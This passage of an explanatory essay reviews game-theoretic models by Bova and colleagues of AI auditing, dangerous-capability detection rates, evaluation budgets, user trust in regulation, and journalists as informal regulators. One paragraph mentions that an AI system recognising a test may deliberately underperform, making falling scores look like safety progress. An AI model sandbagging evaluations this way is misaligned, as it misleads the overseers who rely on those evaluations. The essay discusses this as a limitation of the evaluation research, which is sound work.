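The failsafe has a more basic weakness. Auditors withdraw when firms are too hard to deter, which is a good sign only if what is best for the firms is best for everyone. In the example, the speed advantage is 4 and a disaster does outsiders harm equal to a fifth of the prize. At risks between about 0.63 and 0.76, the public would be better off if firms were safe, but a detection rate of 0.6 isn't enough to deter them, so auditors would stop investing where the public needs them. Bova and colleagues present auditors and government regulation as complements, and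 leave a full comparison of costs and benefits to later work.

### What can tests find?

All these results treat the detection rate as given. Bova and colleagues admit that nobody knows in advance what it will be or how far policy can change it. They suggest estimating it from the reliability of present-day audits, but good auditing would make this harder because it leaves few accidents to learn from. Regulators might then judge auditors by how well they spot minor lapses, which is useful only if the same methods also reveal serious dangers. More money may not improve detection if nobody knows how to test for a new danger.

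In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) study the narrower question of how well a set of tests can track an AI system's dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or helping someone build a biological weapon. The detection rate in the audit model is slightly different because it concerns a company's conduct, and a careful company can still build a dangerous system.

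In the model, danger runs along a single scale, and a system's true level is y. Tests for danger above y never find anything. Below y, the test sensitivity r(u) is the rate at which tests reveal danger around level u. The testers' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test finds danger, so it is a lower bound on y.

Suppose we want the chance that the estimate comes out no higher than some level x. For that to happen, every test between x and y has to miss. A narrow band of tests of width du misses with probability 1 − r(u)du, and multiplying these probabilities together gives

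F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du),

where the integral runs from x to y. The result depends only on the total sensitivity between the two levels. Doubling the sensitivity has the same effect as doubling the distance that the tests cover.

If sensitivity r is the same everywhere, the estimate falls short of the true level by about 1/r on average once y is large. Testers are half a level behind with a sensitivity of 2, and nearly two levels behind with a sensitivity of 0.5.

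### A threshold at level 5

Suppose that danger runs from 0 to 10 and rises by one level per period, and that a government wants to know when systems pass level 5. Bova and colleagues compare a sensitive set of tests with a weaker one, and sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their reported results. They then let sensitivity drop to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if testers ran out of money for new tests. Finally, they swap the order so that the good tests come last. The average delay in the table covers only the cases in which testers notice the crossing before systems reach level 10.

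| Sensitivity up to level 6 | Sensitivity above level 6 | Average delay | Chance of never noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2 | 0.50 | under 0.01% |
| **0.5** | 0.5 | 1.55 | 8% |
| **2** | 0.1 | 0.47 | 9% |
| **0.5** | 0.1 | 1.27 | 41% |
| **0.1** | 2 | 1.40 | 0.03% |
| **0.1** | 0.5 | 2.17 | 12% |

Weak tests do surprisingly well if they continue up the whole scale, because testers get many chances to notice. When testing tails off, the chance of never noticing is exp(−2.4), or 9%, for the sensitive tests and exp(−0.9), or 41%, for the weaker ones. The average delay for the weaker tests falls from 1.55 to 1.27, but only because the late discoveries no longer happen. A regulator that judged its tests by how quickly they had raised past alarms would wrongly conclude that they had improved.

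When the good tests are at the top of the scale, testers nearly always notice the threshold crossing eventually, but they get little warning. When the true level is 5, their average estimate is about 1. Testers do worse when the threshold is in a poorly tested region. If sensitivity is 0.1 above level 6 and the threshold is at 8, they have an 82% chance of missing the crossing, however good the tests are at lower levels.

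The formula can also be roughly linked to the audit model, although Bova and colleagues do not work out this link. If unsafe behaviour means releasing a system one level above the threshold, catching 60% of such releases would require a sensitivity of about 0.92, nearly twice that of the weaker tests.

### Competition and the budget for tests

Bova and colleagues expect competition to make testing tail off. A company that releases its product first gains users, and those users attract others. A company that can guess when a rival will release has an informal deadline, so it keeps its evaluations short and predictable. Testing for the most severe dangers declines most, since those tests may take longest to build and be useful only for later systems.

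In the simulation, companies spend generously on tests at first and then cut back sharply. The early spending pays for tests somewhat ahead of current systems, so the estimates become more accurate for a while. Then systems outgrow the tests, and the estimates fall far behind just after the danger threshold. Good early results can therefore create false confidence. The fall in spending is built into the simulation, so it isn't evidence that companies will make such cuts, but the simulation does show how long the effects could stay hidden.

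Testing can continue after a release, without the same deadline. Bova and colleagues doubt this will make up for the lost time, because the same people need to prepare for the next system. A company under pressure may also dismiss an early warning as a false alarm, in which case better tests would not help.

If money for tests is limited, testers could concentrate all their sensitivity above the threshold, because in the formula the chance of missing a threshold depends only on the sensitivity there. Suppose they can afford a total sensitivity of 5, which is enough for 0.5 across the whole scale. If they put it all between levels 5 and 6 instead, the chance of missing the crossing falls from 8% to 0.7%, and the average delay falls from 1.55 to 0.19. But the estimate then stays at zero until systems reach level 5. The government would have no trend to follow and no time to prepare, and it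 would not find out if it had set the threshold too high.

Testing only near the level of today's systems fails in a different way. Testers would have to predict how dangerous the next systems will be from estimates that are already too low, so the errors accumulate. A sudden acceleration in AI progress could also put new systems beyond the range the tests cover. Bova and colleagues therefore advise dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also advise starting early, since a late start leaves less time to build tests and less information about where to aim them. The advice is sensible, but the model doesn't specify how a government should split the budget.

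### From the model to real evaluations

The numbers in these examples are invented, and Bova and colleagues could not fit their model to real tests. They looked at evaluations by Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their users, and by METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. These evaluations measure how often an AI succeeds at a task or misbehaves, but calculating a test's sensitivity would require knowing how often it misses a capability the AI has.

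Some simplifications probably make the tests look better than they are. The model has no false positives, so testers never have to argue about whether an alarm is real. It puts all dangers on one scale, although the worst risks may come from several capabilities combined, such as long-term planning and deception. It also assumes that sensitivity depends only on the level of danger, but a system that recognises a test may deliberately do badly. Old tests could then become less reliable as systems improve, and falling scores could be mistaken for progress in safety.

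Evaluators already run out of tests hard enough to measure the most capable systems. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the system could do. To do so by testing alone, it would have needed more hard tasks. METR still thought the system probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. In the terms of Bova's model, METR had a lower bound on the system's capability and needed other evidence to judge how far above it the system might be.

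Outside evaluators also have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got one week. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only the more obvious problems, because they lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Most can also only query a model and read its answers, not examine its internal workings, so they can more easily miss a dangerous capability. But a company may change the model during a longer evaluation.

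For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, METR (2026) had 10 business days, half the European figure. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators had closer access and saw much more internal information, but Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But a government relying on the published version would find it hard to check whether the evaluators had missed something, and vigilant incentives depend on that check.

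## When users should trust regulated AI

The audit model does not include users, but developers earn nothing from a product that nobody trusts. Users could therefore put pressure on both developers and regulators. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) asked when that pressure would work. Bova is the second of eleven authors, and the journal version is dated January 2026.

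### Users, developers and regulators

Each game has one user, one developer and one regulator. The user decides whether to trust an AI product, which in this model means using it. The developer decides whether to build it safely, and the regulator decides whether to enforce the rules. Members of each group copy peers who earn more, as firms do in the race model.

A safe product is worth b_U to the user and an unsafe one εb_U, where ε is negative if the product does net harm. The developer earns b_P from each user and pays c_P for safety. The regulator receives b_R whenever someone adopts the product, for instance from a tax on AI sales. Enforcement costs the regulator c_R, plus v if it punishes an unsafe developer, who then loses u. The table shows each party's payoff when the user trusts the product. The figures in brackets use the paper's low-cost case, where b_U = b_P = b_R = 4, u = 1.5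 and c_P = c_R = v = 0.5, with ε set at −0.1.

| Developer and regulator | User | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe, enforces** | b_U (4) | b_P − c_P (3.5) | b_R − c_R (3.5) |
| **Safe, does not enforce** | b_U (4) | b_P − c_P (3.5) | b_R (4) |
| **Unsafe, enforces** | εb_U (−0.4) | b_P − u (2.5) | b_R − c_R − v (3) |
| **Unsafe, does not enforce** | εb_U (−0.4) | b_P (4) | b_R (4) |

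If the user stays away, nobody earns anything, but safe developers still pay c_P and regulators that enforce still pay c_R.

The last column explains why regulation fails. A regulator earns 4 by doing nothing and at most 3.5 by doing its job. If a share x of users trust the product and a share y of developers are safe, enforcement changes the regulator's payoff by

−c_R − x(1 − y)v,

which is always negative. Regulators stop enforcing, and developers then save 0.5 by being unsafe. A larger fine makes no difference because nobody imposes it.

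If ε is negative, users then do not adopt the product. If ε is 0.2, an unsafe product is still worth 0.8 to them, so they all adopt it. In the model, this counts as trust, although these users would make the same choice if they knew that every developer was unsafe.

### Rewards for regulators

Alalawi and colleagues first let the government reward effective regulators. In the model's payoffs, a regulator gets this reward only when it catches an unsafe developer whose product someone is using. The reward is therefore a bounty, a kind of payment that Bova advises against in his work on auditing.

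If the reward is R, regulators now gain from enforcing when x(1 − y)(R − v) is greater than c_R. When all users adopt and the reward is 2, regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers gain from being safe only while more than a third of regulators enforce. This creates a cycle in which unsafe developers attract enforcement, enforcement makes developers safe, and regulators then stop enforcing because there are too few unsafe developers to catch.

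Over a full cycle, the averages equal these break-even points, so developers are safe two-thirds of the time and regulators enforce one-third of the time. The paper doesn't calculate these averages, but they follow from its equations. Doubling the fine would halve average enforcement without changing how often developers are safe. Raising the reward from 2 to 5.5 would increase the safe share to 90%.

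Bounties work better here than in the audit model because developers cannot tell which kind of regulator they will face, so they cannot behave well only when the regulator is effective.

For the reward to work, users must also be willing to adopt AI. In simulations of finite populations, Alalawi and colleagues find that when unsafe AI does users net harm, trust never develops, whatever the reward. Users won't adopt AI while developers are unsafe, developers gain nothing from safety without customers, and regulators can't earn the reward for a product nobody uses.

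### Users who judge the regulator

In the second version, users know each regulator's reputation and trust a product only if its regulator is effective. This can break the deadlock even without a reward.

In the low-cost case, when there is no adoption, developers are unsafe and regulators are idle, a user who would trust an effective regulator behaves just like one who never trusts anybody. Both earn the same, so conditional trust can spread by chance. Once it has spread, a regulator that begins to enforce earns 3 instead of 0, because users adopt the AI. Developers then earn 3.5 if they are safe and 2.5 if they are not. This stage is risky for users, who each lose 0.4 if they trust the regulator before developers have changed. Once developers are safe, users earn 4, regulators earn 3.5, and nobody gains by changing strategy.

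For this outcome to last, the fine must exceed the cost of safety (u > c_P), and the regulator's income from adoption must exceed the cost of enforcement (b_R > c_R). Alalawi and colleagues also test an enforcement cost of 5. A good regulator with safe developers then earns −1, so it stops enforcing the rules and users stop using AI. If unsafe AI would still be worth 0.8 to these users, conditional trust leaves them worse off. The high-cost case may apply to advanced AI, since regulators have to compete with developers for computing power and expert staff.

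The obvious objection is that users may be unable to tell a good regulator from a bad one. In Bova's auditing work even the government can't do this in advance, whereas here every user can, without error or expense. Perfect judgement is more than the model needs, however. With safe developers, good regulation pays as long as

(share of users who trust a good regulator) − (share who trust a bad one) > c_R/b_R.

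In the low-cost case, where enforcement costs 0.5, the gap has to exceed only one-eighth, so most users could be naive or badly informed. It would have to exceed three-quarters if enforcement cost 3. In this extension of the model, however, discerning users do no better than naive ones when all regulators are good, and they do worse if judging takes any effort. Their share could therefore shrink until regulators can safely stop working. The paper avoids this problem because its users can choose only between conditional trust and no trust.

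Because ratings based on catches can act as a hidden bounty, Bova and colleagues want reputation systems to reward truthfulness directly. A good regulator that succeeds in keeping developers safe has no catches to report. If users trusted only regulators with recent catches, it would lose its 3.5 and be left with a cost of 0.5.

Conditional trust avoids this trap only if users can see how carefully a regulator works when it finds nothing. It would help if, as Alalawi and colleagues suggest, regulators registered their planned tests in advance and governments kept a register of AI models so that users could match each evaluation to the right system.

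### Language models in the same roles

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues gave the three roles to language models. Bova is one of the paper's three joint first authors. Each game used three copies of one model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, both since superseded. The prompt described the game and its payoffs and assigned each copy a role. The copies could not communicate. Games lasted one round or ten, and in the ten-round games the copies could respond to earlier choices.

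Some of the language models' choices made little sense given the payoffs. In single rounds without conditional trust, GPT-4o mostly refused AI products when the cost of enforcement was high, even if an unsafe product was still worth 0.8 to the user and adopting was therefore better whatever the other players did. As the regulator, Mistral Large tended to enforce the rules at a cost of 5, which gave it −1 instead of 4 when the developer was safe.

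Conditional trust had opposite effects on the two models. It made GPT-4o more trusting and more compliant, even where enforcement was so expensive that theory predicts a collapse. With Mistral Large, it led to no trust, unsafe development and no enforcement, even where enforcement was cheap and theory predicts success.

Repeated play brought GPT-4o's behavior closer to the theory's predictions. The GPT-4o agents playing developers and regulators began by cooperating and became less cooperative over the ten rounds, while those playing users showed little trust throughout. Mistral Large agents became less cooperative at first, but their cooperation then recovered.

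Buscemi and colleagues also gave one agent at a time a personality, telling a user to be risk-averse or risk-taking, a developer to be aggressive or cooperative, or a regulator to be lenient or strict. With conditional trust and cheap enforcement, both language models in most cases ended up with no trust, unsafe development and no enforcement. For GPT-4o, adding a short description of one player's character often reversed the earlier result.

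The wording of the prompts may matter in other ways. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment with the same software in *Media and responsible AI governance* and printed the whole prompt. In it, a regulator either trusts developers to regulate themselves or demands verification before release. A developer either moves fast or is cautious, and a user either rejects new AI systems or adopts them. The prompt calls the choices Option A and Option B so that a model won't react to a loaded word such as "trust".

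The prompt doesn't match the choices it describes to the option labels, so a model has to work out the match from a list of sixteen outcomes. For these three roles, the order is also reversed, so the choice described second is Option A in the payoffs. Some apparent departures from theory in that experiment could therefore be misreadings of the options.

Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that GPT-4o may have absorbed real public distrust of AI from its training data. Their experiment had no human players, so it can't show whether either model behaves like people. The two models' results differ so much that they can't both be good stand-ins for people. A company is even harder to imitate, because its decisions come from many people with different interests and the results affect it for years. The experiment is better evidence of how these models might act if someone used them to help write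 or enforce rules, and Buscemi and colleagues warn against automating that work.

### Journalists as informal regulators

Users who trust conditionally need a source of information, so Balabanova and colleagues, again including Bova, add a fourth group of journalists and other commentators. A commentator can investigate, which lowers their payoff by c_I but always gives the right answer, or guess and be wrong half the time. A correct recommendation raises the commentator's payoff by b_I through reputation, and a wrong one lowers it by c_w. The journal version of the paper appeared online in April 2026.

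If all users follow the recommendations, investigating pays when

(b_I + c_w)/2 > c_I.

With c_w at 1 and an investigation cost of 0.5, any benefit from being right is enough for commentators to investigate. If the investigation cost is 5, which Balabanova and colleagues consider less realistic, the benefit has to exceed 9, or 19 if only half of users pay attention. Below these levels, commentators guess, and unsafe development increases.

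Commentators can investigate either developers or regulators. If they expose an unsafe developer, it loses its customers and earns 0 instead of 3.5, a worse outcome for it than paying the fine. Developers then become safe without any regulator, and regulators stop enforcing. If commentators report on regulators instead, they give users the information they need for conditional trust, but regulators must still be able to afford enforcement.

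*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), which Bova co-authored, presents a companion model without a regulator. Users can follow a free information source that is no better than a coin toss or pay for one that is right with probability q. If everyone pays for the better source, safe developers win a share q of users and unsafe ones win 1 − q. Safety is then worthwhile if it costs less than (2q − 1) times the value of a customer. With q at 0.9 and a customer worth 0.4, the limit is 0.32. In the simulations, safe development breaks down at a cost of about 0.25, because not everyone pays for good information.

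When products are safe, users have little reason to keep paying for good reporting. If the better source costs 0.05, its readers get an average payoff of 0.31, while users who adopt everything get 0.40. Blind adoption spreads, developers exploit it, and good reporting becomes valuable again. These cycles keep some safe development going, but they don't always start. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixes of behaviour, and 38.6% ended with unsafe products that nobody used. In their simulations of finite populations where users and developers occasionally experiment, the populations could escape that state.

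The press has had some influence of this kind. In 2024, Google changed its AI search summaries after social media and news outlets spread the story that one had recommended putting glue on pizza. Such a mistake is easy to spot and affects the user. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only harm to users. If a product mainly endangers other people, its users have no reason in the model to abandon it, so reporting would have to influence voters or regulators instead.

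### Trust as checking less often

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Bova and 22 co-authors define trust as checking an AI system less often, not as adopting it. Researchers can observe this directly, for example by recording whether someone verifies a chatbot's answers.

A user and a developer interact for ten rounds. Some users always adopt the product and others never do. A third type checks in every round and leaves if the developer is unsafe. A trusting user starts the same way but, after three safe rounds, checks only a quarter of the time. A distrustful user likewise checks less often after three unsafe rounds. When the developer is safe, trust reduces the total amount of checking by just over half.

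Bashir and colleagues find three simple long-run outcomes:

- Developers are unsafe and nobody adopts their products. This is stable if unsafe AI harms users.
- Developers are unsafe and everybody adopts anyway. This is stable if unsafe AI still benefits users and the penalty is lower than the extra cost of safety.
- Developers are safe and everybody adopts. This is stable if the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety.

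According to the paper's summary, checks must also be easy enough for users to make at least occasionally if they are to reach the third outcome. In the equations, the penalty alone keeps that outcome stable, and users in it don't check at all. Easy checks matter because they help a population reach that outcome and can restrain developers when the penalty is too low.

In the main example, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round after paying 0.5 for safety. With a penalty of only 0.1, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but averages 0.39 from one who does, because that user leaves after the first round. Safety is therefore more profitable if more than about 11% of users check. It is hard to keep that many users checking, because they pay for checks but gain nothing from them while developers are safe. In simulations with this weak penalty, cheap checks lead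 to safe development, and checks costing 0.5 lead to repeated breakdowns and recoveries. When checks cost 1, a quarter of what a safe product is worth, both safety and adoption collapse.

Bashir and colleagues repeated the analysis with users and developers who learn from their own trial and error instead of copying others. Safe development then persisted at higher checking costs and collapsed only at about 2. With more frequent experimentation, 56% of developers were still safe at that cost, because some users keep checking even when it doesn't seem worthwhile. When users learned quickly and rarely experimented, safety collapsed at a cost of 1. How high checking costs can go before safety collapses therefore depends heavily on the assumption about learning, which is untested in the audit model.

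The model also assumes that an unsafe developer is fined whenever someone uses its product. If regulators caught only 60% of unsafe developers, the fine would have to exceed 0.83, rather than 0.5, to have the same effect. The model likewise assumes that a user who checks always learns whether the developer is safe. This is reasonable when checking for a wrong answer or faulty code, but much less so for a dangerous capability that professional evaluators struggle to measure. In that case, the user would have to check the evaluator instead.
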